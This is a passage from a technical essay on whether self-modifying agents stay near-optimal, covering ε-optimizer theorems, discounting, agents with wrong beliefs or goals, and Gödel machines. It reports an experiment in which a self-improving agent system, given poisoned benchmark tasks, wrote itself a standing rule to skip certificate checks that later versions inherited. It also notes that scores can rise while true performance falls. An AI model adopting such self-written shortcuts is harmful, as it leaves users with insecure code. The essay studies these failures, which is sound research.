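Statistical safeguards can also fail to bound catastrophic losses in rare cases. *SGM (2025)* describes a system that tests proposed modifications on fresh evidence and controls the risk of accepting one that is not an improvement, but its formal guarantee does not bound such losses.

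### Is self-modification to blame?

The chain of policies declines through self-modification, but a robot that cannot modify itself can decline in the same way. Suppose a "clock robot" has a single fixed policy, which is to water up to step 66 and wait from step 67 onwards. It waters and waits at the same steps as the chain, so it also loses less than 0.01 when measured from step 1 and everything when measured from step 67. Being an ε-optimizer at the start therefore guarantees little about late behaviour, with or without self-modification.

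Economists had already met this problem in game theory. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish two ways of requiring a player's strategy to be within ε of the best. The *ex ante* standard, which goes back to Radner (1980), discounts any gain from changing strategy back to the start of the game. The *contemporaneous* standard measures the gain at the time the player would change strategy.

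One of their examples has a single player, who chooses between L and R in each period. L continues the game, and R ends it with a payoff of −1, so the best strategy is to play L for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a player who plans to play R in period 44 (counting from 0) meets the ex ante standard, because the plan loses only 0.0097 when valued at the beginning. The loss is 1 when valued in the period R is played, so for any ε below 1, only playing L for ever meets the contemporaneous standard.

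The choice of standard can reverse a prediction. Mailath and colleagues consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players know the number of rounds in advance. Each would gain 1 by defecting in the last round. If the game is long enough, this gain is negligible when judged from the start, so cooperating until someone defects meets the ex ante standard. Under the contemporaneous standard, with ε below 1, both players must defect in every round. In a finite game the two standards agree once ε is small enough, but how small it must be depends on how heavily the players discount the last rounds. In an infinite game the standards can disagree for every ε above 0.

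Tětek and colleagues informally define an ε-optimizer as an agent within ε of the best in any situation it could get into. Theorem 7, however, requires this only at the start. So does Theorem 14, which combines several kinds of error and states that an agent without self-modification keeps its original ε at every later step. The clock robot is a counterexample to that statement. A fixed policy keeps its ε if it is within ε of the best at *every* history, and Theorem 14 needs this stronger assumption.

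The two kinds of agent differ under the stronger assumption. If someone installed *W1* at step 500, it would water, select *W2* and start a fresh run of 66 good steps, so its loss measured from step 500 would again be less than 0.01. The same is true at any other history, so *W1* is an ε-optimizer everywhere. The clock robot is not, because at step 500 it just waits. But a robot that starts with *W1* replaces it after one step with *W2*, which has only 65 good steps ahead of it and a loss of 0.0106, just over the permitted 0.01. Each later policy on the list has a loss about 11% larger than the one before, until the watering stops.

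| Where the agent must be within ε of the best | Agent with a fixed policy | Self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|
| At step 1 only | may lose everything later | may lose everything later |
| First policy, at every history | never loses more than ε | may lose everything later |
| Policy in force, at every step | never loses more than ε | never loses more than ε |

The claim that self-modification causes the decline is therefore true only in the middle case. Self-modification adds no new behaviour, but it removes the assurance a designer could get by checking the first policy. A designer who verified that a fixed policy is within ε of the best at every history could rely on it for ever. The same check on a self-modifying agent's first policy would give the designer almost no information about the policy it uses at step 67.

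How much this matters for a real machine depends on where its error comes from. Suppose a robot chooses each action, including its next policy, by running a search that always comes within ε of the best. If every successor runs an equally good search, the robot stays within ε throughout, as in the bottom row. The decline in Theorem 7 requires the robot to give up accuracy repeatedly as it selects successors. The definition of an ε-optimizer allows this but is no reason to expect it.

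A learning agent may be unable to meet even the standard in the bottom row, since it has to make mistakes in order to learn. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, use a more forgiving one. They count the steps at which an agent is more than ε short of the best value, measured at that step, and ask whether the total has a limit. Their algorithm, MERL, knows only that its environment is one of $N$ possibilities. It explores while those possibilities still disagree about what some policy is worth, and it discards any environment whose predictions are too far from the rewards that it receives. With high probability, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of

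$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, however long the agent runs. Heavier discounting *improves* this guarantee: moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9 divides the expression by 1,000. The chain of policies has no such limit, because every policy from *W2* onwards is more than 0.01 short of the best. Like other learning algorithms, MERL counts as a fixed policy in the model of self-modification, and its guarantee would lapse if the agent replaced its learning rule.

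### Restoring an earlier policy

The second part of Theorem 7 is more encouraging. If the first policy is within ε of the best at some later history, restoring it there lowers the agent's future value by at most ε, however the agent has changed in the meantime, and may raise it a great deal. Restoring *W1* at step 67 raises the robot's future value from 0 to about 9.99. An operator who restored *W1* every 50 steps would keep the robot watering for ever. Restoring the first policy would not help the clock robot, because that is the policy that fails.

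The second part is about value and doesn't establish whether anyone can carry out the restoration. Someone has to keep a copy of the first policy, notice when to use it, and be able to install it even if the agent prefers its current policy. The first policy must also still suit the environment, which is a strong assumption because the environment may have changed.

*Gödel Agent (2024)* illustrates the value of being able to return to an earlier version. It describes a language-model agent that rewrites its own code, including the code it uses to improve itself. In 100 trials on MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in several languages, the agent's performance dropped temporarily in 92. In 4, the agent terminated unexpectedly, typically after damaging its own improvement module. Only 14 trials ended with worse performance than the initial policy, partly because the agent could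 return to an earlier version when its results declined.

These figures show that bad modifications were common in 2024 and that most did no lasting harm. They are weaker evidence about the kind of decline in Theorem 7, because the agent in these trials could see its score fall and react, whereas in the chain the score stays perfect until the damage is complete. The 4% of trials that ended in termination also show a limit of self-repair, since an agent that has broken the module it uses to make changes cannot use it to undo the break.

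### The role of discounting

In slides on their results, Tětek and colleagues blame exponential discounting and call for research into alternatives. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a loss of δ at step $t$ also counts as δ at the start. An agent within ε of optimal at the start could then never have an expected loss of more than ε, whether or not it modifies itself.

If the agent runs for ever, discounting more slowly would only postpone the problem. The weights on later steps must have a finite total, or the sum of utility could be infinite. So after some step the remaining weights add up to less than ε, and an agent that optimises only to within ε may do anything from then on. Suppose the weights were 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, instead of powers of 0.9. If the permitted error is 0.1% of the ceiling in both cases, the agent with exponential discounting can lose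 everything by step 67, and the agent with slower discounting by about step 610.

Whether the decline is a problem depends on why the discount factor is there. If the designers care a hundred times less about step 45 than about step 1, the agent's total loss is at most ε by their own standard. Tětek and colleagues expect the more common reason to be that planning for the distant future may take too much computation. In that case the designers care about step 45 as much as about step 1, so the loss is real for them.

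### From possible decline to likely decline

The chain of policies is an extreme case because all of its errors are in the same direction, with every policy handing over to a slightly worse one and none ever recovering. Tětek and colleagues note that the results could be quite different if errors were random, for example if they were negligible on average but varied widely. They leave that case to future work, along with the question of how large a safety margin designers would need.

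A calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the watering robot normally selects a good successor, but at each step has a small, independent chance of selecting a policy that waits for ever. If that chance is about 1 in 9,000, the expected loss measured from step 1 is 0.01, the most that the definition permits for ε = 0.01. By step 67, the robot has a 0.7% chance of having made the mistake, and its expected loss is about 0.08. The chain of policies starts with almost the same loss, but its loss at step 67 is 10. The robot's expected loss is only about 1.1 at step 1,000. It eventually approaches 10 because the mistake is permanent, but this takes thousands of steps rather than dozens.

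*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* models random modifications in more detail. The current agent generates each modification using material from its failures, and the theory treats the modification as a random draw whose distribution depends on that agent. Adopting one modification therefore changes the odds for the next. This is closer to how language-model agents work than a fixed limit on error is. But the theory assumes that the distribution of users' tasks stays the same however the agent changes. It leaves out agents whose actions change the situations they face later, while the model behind Theorem 7 includes such agents.

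Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that knew its own error rate would be more reluctant to modify itself. They doubt that this knowledge would necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. The definition of an ε-optimizer already accounts for future mistakes, since it depends on what the agent's successors will actually do. An agent that could reason more accurately about its own fallibility than about the rest of the world might do better, but this would require a different model.

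Some learning algorithms allow for their own mistakes in a limited way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent has to reach a gold coin and can drink a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its actions become random and it has trouble reaching the gold. Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, including the mistakes, and so learns that drinking leads to poor results. An algorithm that learns only about the best possible policy still rates walking straight to the gold as the right plan after a drink, although it will hardly ever manage to do so. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later showed that whether an algorithm makes such allowances depends on the exact objective it optimises, and that the usual division into on-policy and off-policy algorithms does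 not predict it.

Sarsa learns caution by drinking the whisky, doing badly, and trying again. An agent cannot learn this way from a modification that it makes once and cannot reverse. The robot with the chain of policies would get no warning from experience either, because it has 66 good steps before the first bad one.

Designers might instead try to make each change smaller than the last. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution (2024)* proposes giving an agent goals about how its own goals may change. For agents whose goals should settle down, it relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of modification brings any two possible goal systems closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeated rounds converge on a single goal system. For example, if the first round shifts a goal by 0.01 and each later shift is at most 0.9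 times the previous one, the total shift never exceeds 0.1. In the chain of policies, by contrast, the loss is multiplied by 1/0.9 at each step. Being an ε-optimizer does not make an agent's changes shrink, so designers would have to ensure this separately.

Evidence from current systems shows that faults can outlast many modifications, but not that they grow exponentially. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted tasks with unreliable security certificates in the system's benchmark. The system then added a standing instruction to skip checking such certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after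 further rounds on a clean benchmark. The experiment gives no rate at which the fault became worse.

For systems that accept modifications based on a score, *The Self-Improvement Problem (2026)* shows that the score can rise in every round while true performance falls, but it too leaves open the rate at which the two can diverge. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes the broader complaint that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design their own successors. Theorem 7 does not supply one. It shows that a small initial error does not by itself rule out a very large loss later, but estimating the probability of that loss requires a model of how the errors arise.

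## Perfect optimisers with wrong goals, beliefs or discount rates

The decline in Theorem 7 occurs in an agent that has the right utility function, belief and discount factor but chooses slightly badly. Tětek and colleagues also study the reverse case, an agent that optimises perfectly but has errors in one or more of these three, which they call the agent's *knowledge*. If those errors stay within fixed limits, the worst possible loss is also bounded, and the bound is the same at every time step.

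A perfect optimiser judges every modification by its current knowledge and never selects a policy that is worse by that standard. Suppose the plant robot slightly underrates watering. It may water too seldom forever, but it sees no gain in a successor that departs further from its current values. Its mistakes therefore persist but do not compound. They can still be very harmful, because the limit on the harm may be high from the start even though it does not grow.

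### From wrong estimates to lost value

Lemma 8 turns errors of estimation into lost value. Let $V$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V$ the value that the agent calculates from its knowledge. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every policy and every history. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\pi$ the one the agent follows. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}(h) - \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat V^{\pi^*}(h) \;\le\; \hat V^{\pi}(h) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

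The outer inequalities hold because the estimates are accurate to within ε, and the middle one holds because the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate. So the agent's policy is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, which makes the agent a 2ε-optimizer. If the estimates can be off by 0.5, policies worth 9 and 8 can both be estimated at 8.5, and the agent may lose 1 by choosing the worse one.

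For a self-modifying agent, the middle inequality has to hold for the policy it is using at each step. The safety theorem for perfect optimisers guarantees this, so the same 2ε applies throughout the agent's life.

The two results differ partly because the lemma requires accurate estimates at *every* history, whereas Theorem 7 requires good optimisation only at the start. Suppose the robot should get a utility of 1 for watering and 0 for waiting, but its utility function is correct only up to step 66 and reversed from step 67. With γ = 0.9, its estimates at step 1 are off by less than 0.01, yet it loses all the utility available from step 67 onwards. Estimates that are accurate only at the start therefore guarantee as little as optimisation that is good only at the start.

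When both kinds of agent meet the stricter standard, only the self-modifying agent can decline step by step. The standard requires the self-modifying agent's first policy to be within ε of the best at every history, and the perfect optimiser's estimates to be within ε at every history.

### A wrong utility function

Suppose the agent's utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at every history. The error in value is then at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and Lemma 8 doubles it. This is Theorem 9:

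$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, and it can reach that limit. The robot can water in the morning, which is truly worth 1, or at noon, which is truly worth 0.98. Its own utility function assigns 0.99 to both, so it may always water at noon and lose 0.02 at every step, or 0.2 in total after discounting.

The bound is 2ε as a share of the ceiling, whatever the discount factor, which makes this the mildest of the three errors. But ε is the largest error at any history. A utility function that is perfect in ordinary situations but assigns maximum utility to one worthless outcome has an ε of 1, and a perfect optimiser would look for that outcome. The bound reaches the ceiling once ε is 0.5.

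### A wrong belief

For beliefs, Tětek and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the believed and true probabilities of any set of percepts. Theorem 11 limits the loss to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

To derive it, imagine the believed world and the true world running side by side under the same policy. One can match them so that they return the same percept with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step. After $n$ percepts they still agree with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. While they agree, the utility is the same in both, and after they part it can differ by at most 1. The error in value is therefore at most

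$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

and Lemma 8 doubles it. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.65 out of 10.

The sum starts at $n = 0$ because Tětek and colleagues count value from the utility of the current history, which no later percept can change. In the earlier formula for $Q$, value starts with the utility that follows the *next* percept, so each term involves one more uncertain percept. The limit is then larger by a factor of 1/γ, or about 1.83. The printed derivation mixes the two conventions, but its result is correct for the one that Tětek and colleagues define. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same formula for the error in a single policy's value and prove that no smaller bound is possible. Older versions of their result added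 a new error of ε at every step, which allowed the total misplaced probability to exceed 1. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100, doubling the older bound gives a loss of up to 198, while doubling the exact one gives 99.5.

Even 99.5 guarantees almost nothing, and the actual loss can be large. Suppose the plant dies at the first dry reading, and utility is 1 for as long as it lives. Rainwater practically never lets the soil dry out, while tap water lets it dry out 2% of the time. The robot believes that each fails 1% of the time, so its error is 0.01, and it may always use tap water. With γ = 0.9 it loses about 1.53 out of 10. With γ = 0.99 it loses about 66 out of 100, because the plant has more time to die within the period that matters.

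This example also shows that the constant limit leaves out irreversible damage from past choices. The plant has roughly an even chance of being dead by step 35. Once it is dead, no policy can earn anything, so the best available value and the measured loss are both 0. In their slides, Tětek and colleagues describe the performance of agents with wrong knowledge as constant over time, but the constant quantity is the limit on how much value the agent's *future* choices can lose.

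Under absolute error, believing that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance when its true probability is 1% counts as a small mistake. Relative error is a stricter standard, which requires the believed probability of every percept to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true one. Tětek and colleagues state that their bound is tight to within a factor of 4 even under this standard. But their example doesn't meet it, because the believed probability of the rare percept is about half the true one. Their claim therefore lacks a proof, and beliefs that meet the stricter standard may be considerably safer.

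### A wrong discount factor

An impatient agent has a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ\*. Theorem 13 finds its worst loss by solving an optimisation problem. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected utility at step $t$ under the truly best policy minus the expected utility under the agent's policy. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{*\,t-1}\Delta_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Delta_t \le 0, \qquad -1\le\Delta_t\le 1.$$

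The constraint expresses the fact that the agent's policy is the best one by its own discount factor. In the worst case, the agent's policy gains as much as possible early and loses as much as possible later. To see why, raise some later difference $\Delta_j$ by a small amount $x$ and lower an earlier one, $\Delta_i$, by $\gamma^{j-i}x$. The constraint still holds, but the loss by the correct discount factor goes up because γ\* gives the later step more weight than γ does. One can repeat this until every early difference is −1 and every late one is +1, with at most one step in between. That step is $k = \lceil -1/\log_2\gamma\rceil$, roughly the point by which the agent has spent half of its total weight, and the largest loss is

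$$\frac{\gamma^{*\,k}-\left(1-\gamma^{*\,k-1}\right)}{1-\gamma^*} + \gamma^{*\,k-1}\Delta_k, \qquad\text{where}\quad \Delta_k = \frac{\gamma^{1-k}-1-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fraction on the left is the sum over all steps except $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the difference at step $k$ that makes the constraint hold with equality.

For γ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.99, $k$ is 7 and the loss is about 87 out of 100. For example, the robot might be able to water the plant from a tank that lasts six days and a little of the seventh, or spend seven days laying a pipe, leaving the plant without water, and then water it for ever. With γ = 0.9, both plans are worth 4.78, so the robot may choose the tank. With γ\* = 0.99, the tank is worth 6 and the pipe is worth 93.

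An agent with a smaller error, γ = 0.98, can still lose about 42. Tětek and colleagues also give an approximation for γ close to 1, but the printed formula lacks a minus sign in the exponent. For γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, the printed formula gives a loss of 114, which is more than the agent could have had in total. The corrected formula, $(2\gamma^{*\,-1/\log_2\gamma}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, gives 87.

### Random errors

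Theorems 10 and 12 show that errors in random directions need not cancel out. In Theorem 10, the agent's utility at each history is too high or too low by ε, with equal probability and independently of other histories. (Utilities must still lie between 0 and 1.) One action is truly worth 1 and the other $1-2\varepsilon$. A quarter of the time, the errors make the two look equal, and the agent may take the worse one. Its expected loss is $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, a quarter of the worst case.

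Theorem 12 does the same for beliefs, in an environment like the one with the fragile plant. The agent takes the riskier action with a probability of at least one in eight at each step, and the expected loss is within a factor of 16 of the worst-case bound. The following figures are for ε = 0.01:

| | γ = 0.9 (ceiling 10) | γ = 0.99 (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility, worst case | 0.20 | 2.0 |
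| Wrong utility, random errors | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Wrong belief, upper bound | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Wrong belief, worst example | 1.53 | 66.4 |
| Wrong belief, random errors | 0.11 | 11.0 |

Random errors do harm because the agent takes the option that looks best, which is often one it overrates. Errors that average to zero across all options therefore skew towards overestimates among the options it chooses. The figures come from environments that Tětek and colleagues built to be sensitive to such errors, and an agent would lose less where the differences in value between its options are larger than the errors.

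### Several errors at once

Theorem 14 covers an agent that has wrong knowledge and optimises imperfectly. It starts from a perfect agent, adds one fault at a time and sums the losses. Only the term for imperfect optimisation grows with time.

The sum needs correcting when the discount factor is wrong, because it adds losses measured with γ to a loss measured with γ\*. With γ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 under the agent's own discount factor can be a loss of 0.18 under the correct one. The conversion factor, $(\gamma^*/\gamma)^{k-1}$, is always below 2, so doubling the losses measured with γ is enough.

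A slightly wrong belief combined with a tiny optimisation error can cause a more serious problem. An ε-optimizer may neglect histories that it considers very unlikely, and a wrong belief can make common histories look unlikely. Suppose the robot believes that its sensor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of glitching at each step, while the true chance is 1%. Its policy is to water until the first glitch and then select a successor that waits forever. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss from this policy is less than $10^{-10}$ under the robot's own belief, so the robot is an ε-optimizer at the start for a very small ε. By step 100 it has about a 63% chance of having stopped watering, and its expected loss is above 6 out of 10. The sum in Theorem 14 would give a bound of only 1.65. To rule this out, the agent has to choose well even after events that it considered very unlikely.

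Tětek and colleagues note that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. Heavier discounting makes the agent less sensitive to errors in its belief, but also makes it impatient. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99, the belief is off by 0.01 and optimisation is perfect. An agent that uses 0.99 may lose up to 99.5. An agent that uses 0.97 may lose about 59 through impatience and 16 through its belief. After the correction, its total loss is at most 85.

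Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found the same trade-off in agents that estimate their environment from data. A lower discount factor reduces the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal, so the agent is less likely to pick one that fits the noise in its data. In randomly generated environments where the correct factor was 0.99, planning with a lower factor could give better results, and the best factor rose as the agent had more data. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) adds that shorter horizons may help especially when the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. But for a self-modifying agent that also optimises imperfectly, a lower discount factor speeds up the decline in Theorem 7, so lowering it can weaken one guarantee while strengthening another.

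### What kind of error limited computation produces

Whether a real machine's losses stay within a constant bound depends on how its limitations affect its choices. Those limitations act like wrong knowledge only if a single utility function, belief and discount factor, all close to the correct ones, would explain every choice the agent and its successors make.

A planner with a short horizon can fail this test, although a short horizon resembles impatience. Jiang and colleagues note that tree-search planners usually convert a discount factor into a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. A robot that plans ten steps ahead and replans at every step will water for ever. But if it can choose its successor, it rates *W* the same as a policy that waters for ten steps and then waits for ever. It may select that policy and lose everything afterwards. A perfect optimiser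 with γ = 0.9 would reject the policy because it gives step 11 about a third of the weight of step 1. Theorem 13 protects an agent that gives later steps less and less weight, but not one that ignores all steps beyond a fixed horizon.

Limited computation can also make an agent with perfect knowledge optimise imperfectly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an ordinary computer can calculate an ε-optimal policy for an agent that knows its environment. For an exactly optimal policy, it shows only that a program can produce answers that eventually become correct, without indicating when they have. The difficulty arises when two actions have equal value, because ever closer estimates never prove that the values are equal. An agent that must act in finite time therefore has reason to accept an ε-optimal policy. This kind of ε-optimality is the safer one because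 it holds at every history, and the loss stays within ε if every successor repeats the calculation to the same accuracy.

The results on wrong knowledge do not cover mistakes about what a modification does, such as the chess agent taking `setAgentUtility` for a display command. An agent can make such a mistake even if its utility function, belief and discount factor are all correct. Working out what a complicated program will do takes a lot of computation, so a bounded agent may well get it wrong.

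Several experiments on language-model agents try to separate what a model knows from what it does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) does this fairly cleanly, using a task in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It reports that 89% of the model's written calculations identified the right option, yet the model often chose the best of the options it had already tried.

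Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. All four identified 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week, but two had higher average costs than a simple rule that ignored every symptom. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed at acting, not at perceiving. Some of these failures may still be errors of knowledge in the sense used here. One model correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted the shipments stuck behind it as usable stock, so it was wrong about what would happen if it ordered nothing, which is what it did.

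Reasoning can also change which of the two kinds of error causes more of a model's loss. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its moves in a grid world. Before the model reasoned, acting against its own beliefs accounted for 0.467 of an average loss of 0.681, and uncertainty about its position and the state of the grid accounted for the rest. After it reasoned, acting against its beliefs accounted for 0.268 of an average loss of 0.582, so uncertainty accounted for more than half. This division is rough because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

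Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into a part that recurred and a part that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the varying part became. Fixed but wrong knowledge would not normally produce different answers to the same question, so the varying errors look more like errors of optimisation. They also look more like the random mistakes that make a self-modifying agent decline slowly than like the errors in the chain of policies, which all point the same way. None of these experiments let a model choose its own successor, so they don't directly measure how fast such errors would accumulate.

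## Modifications that require a proof: the Gödel machine

An agent that may misjudge its modifications could limit itself to those it can prove useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, turned this rule into a design for a program that may change any part of itself, including the rule. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. Schmidhuber proved that every modification the machine makes is optimal in a particular sense, but the theorem does not ensure that the machine ever finds one to make.

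### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The *solver* acts in the world and can be any existing program, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The *proof searcher* looks for modifications and for proofs that they are useful. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right].$$

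Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's life. The probability distribution $\mu$ belongs to a set $M$, which reflects what the designers know about the environment. A step is a single operation of the hardware, so proof search uses up part of the lifetime. This formula has no discount factor, but designers may substitute any utility function they can write in the machine's formal language.

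The searcher reasons from axioms in the initial code, which cover six subjects:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- which inputs count as reward, and what computations and actions cost
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the initial content of the memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function

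The code therefore contains a description of itself. This is possible without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

The searcher tries many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of memory as an observed fact, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, which would carry out the modification.

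The search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*, a statement of the form

$$u\left[s(t_1) \text{ with switchbit} = 1,\; Env(t_1)\right] \;>\; u\left[s(t_1) \text{ with switchbit} = 0,\; Env(t_1)\right].$$

At time $t_1$, the machine runs *switchprog* if the switchbit is 1; otherwise it carries on as before and keeps searching for other modifications. Once it has a proof, the machine checks that $t_1$ is still far enough in the future, sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and runs *switchprog*. That program can overwrite the solver, the searcher and the requirement for a proof. It cannot overwrite a few parts of memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

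### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 assumes that the designers can formalise the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. It states that running a *switchprog* after proving a target theorem always has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof depends on the right-hand side of the inequality being the utility of continuing to search, which includes the benefit of every modification the searcher would later find. If waiting for a better modification were worth more than making this one, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. In a variant with ≥ in place of >, the machine also accepts changes that make no difference to utility.

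The left-hand side covers the rest of the machine's life under the new program, including any changes that program makes to itself. If the new program would later wreck itself, that loss would count in full. A single proof therefore covers all later modifications, which is Schmidhuber's reply to the objection that the theorem protects only the first one. The chain of policies that reaches the bound in Theorem 7 needs an agent that accepts small losses, and a target theorem allows none. Covering all later modifications makes the proof harder, since the machine has to reason about everything its successor will do. If the successor also acts on proofs, the machine needs grounds to trust them, and Löb's theorem makes such grounds hard to establish.

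Consistency is too weak an assumption for this argument. Suppose the plant robot's axioms state that watering dries the soil and waiting moistens it. These axioms are consistent, but the robot can use them to prove that it should stop watering. The argument needs true axioms and rules of inference that preserve truth. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also assume only consistency when they prove, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that the guarantee carries over to an equivalent design built from programs that simulate themselves.

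### Changing the utility function

The machine may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one. Like the realistic agent, it would therefore reject a function that gave huge rewards for nothing. The rule permits some changes, such as Omohundro's example of deleting an unused part of a large utility function to free memory.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, make this condition explicit in their notation. They distinguish the evaluating state from the state being evaluated, and always take the utility function from the first. Taking it from the second would produce something like the hedonistic agent, which adopts a constant utility of 1.

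But they take the model of the environment from the state under evaluation, because the machine has to update that model as it acts. As printed, their formula seems to let a modification score very well by the old utility function if it replaces the plant robot's model with one in which the soil is always moist. The original design avoids this problem because its probabilities come from the axioms that the machine holds when it constructs the proof.

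Neither version protects against a bad initial goal. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program. Schmidhuber also describes environments in which the machine maximises reward by repeating one simple action for ever, as quickly as possible. In such an environment it may delete most of its software, including the searcher, and this would be optimal under the theorem.

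### Switching now or searching on

For example, suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left and divides them equally between solver and searcher. The solver needs 100 steps per task and earns 1 for each, so the machine will earn 5,000 if it never modifies itself.

The searcher now finds a program that cuts the time per task to 50 steps. Installing it takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine does nothing else. If the search continues, it will eventually find a better program, which cuts the time to 40 steps and takes just as long to install. The better program also deletes the searcher, so that the solver gets all the remaining steps. There is nothing else to find. The 50-step program could either delete the searcher or keep it.

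| Delay before the 40-step program turns up | Keep searching | Install the 50-step program, delete the searcher | Install the 50-step program, keep the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 24,550 | 19,800 | 24,350 |
| 100,000 steps | 22,750 | 19,800 | 23,000 |
| 400,000 steps | 16,750 | 19,800 | 18,500 |
| never | 5,000 | 19,800 | 9,900 |

With a delay of 400,000 steps, for instance, continuing to search earns 2,000 during the delay. Installation then leaves 590,000 steps, enough for another 14,750 tasks. Deleting the searcher at once earns more, 19,800, so the target theorem for deletion is true. The machine permanently gives up a better program because waiting for it would earn less in total. A machine with a faster searcher might have been right to wait. "Globally optimal" therefore means better than what *this* searcher would have achieved by continuing, and many better programs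 may exist.

The machine also has to prove the inequality even though the delay is unknown. Deleting the searcher is worthwhile only if the delay is longer than 247,500 steps, and keeping it is worthwhile if the delay is longer than 50,000. One way to prove the inequality is to show that no program can do the task in fewer than 50 steps, in which case waiting cannot help. Otherwise the machine must prove something about what its own search will find and when.

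Schmidhuber expects limited modifications to be easier to justify than total ones. For example, if an agent's fridge is empty at 8.00 pm and the shops close at 8.30, it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later. The machine does not have to calculate the exact utility of either option, only to show which option has the higher utility.

He also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, since the change takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime. But a faster searcher is useful only if there is something for it to find, so even for this change the machine needs a proof that further search has a good enough chance of success. In the "never" row, if the machine spent 10,000 steps on speeding up the searcher, it would lose 50 tasks and gain nothing.

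### How long the first proof takes

Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique $w$ time in proportion to a probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter techniques. With $K$ possible instructions, a technique of $l$ instructions can have probability $K^{-l}$. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique with $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. These limits double with each phase, so a technique that needs $f$ steps finishes after a total of at most about $4f/P(w)$ steps.

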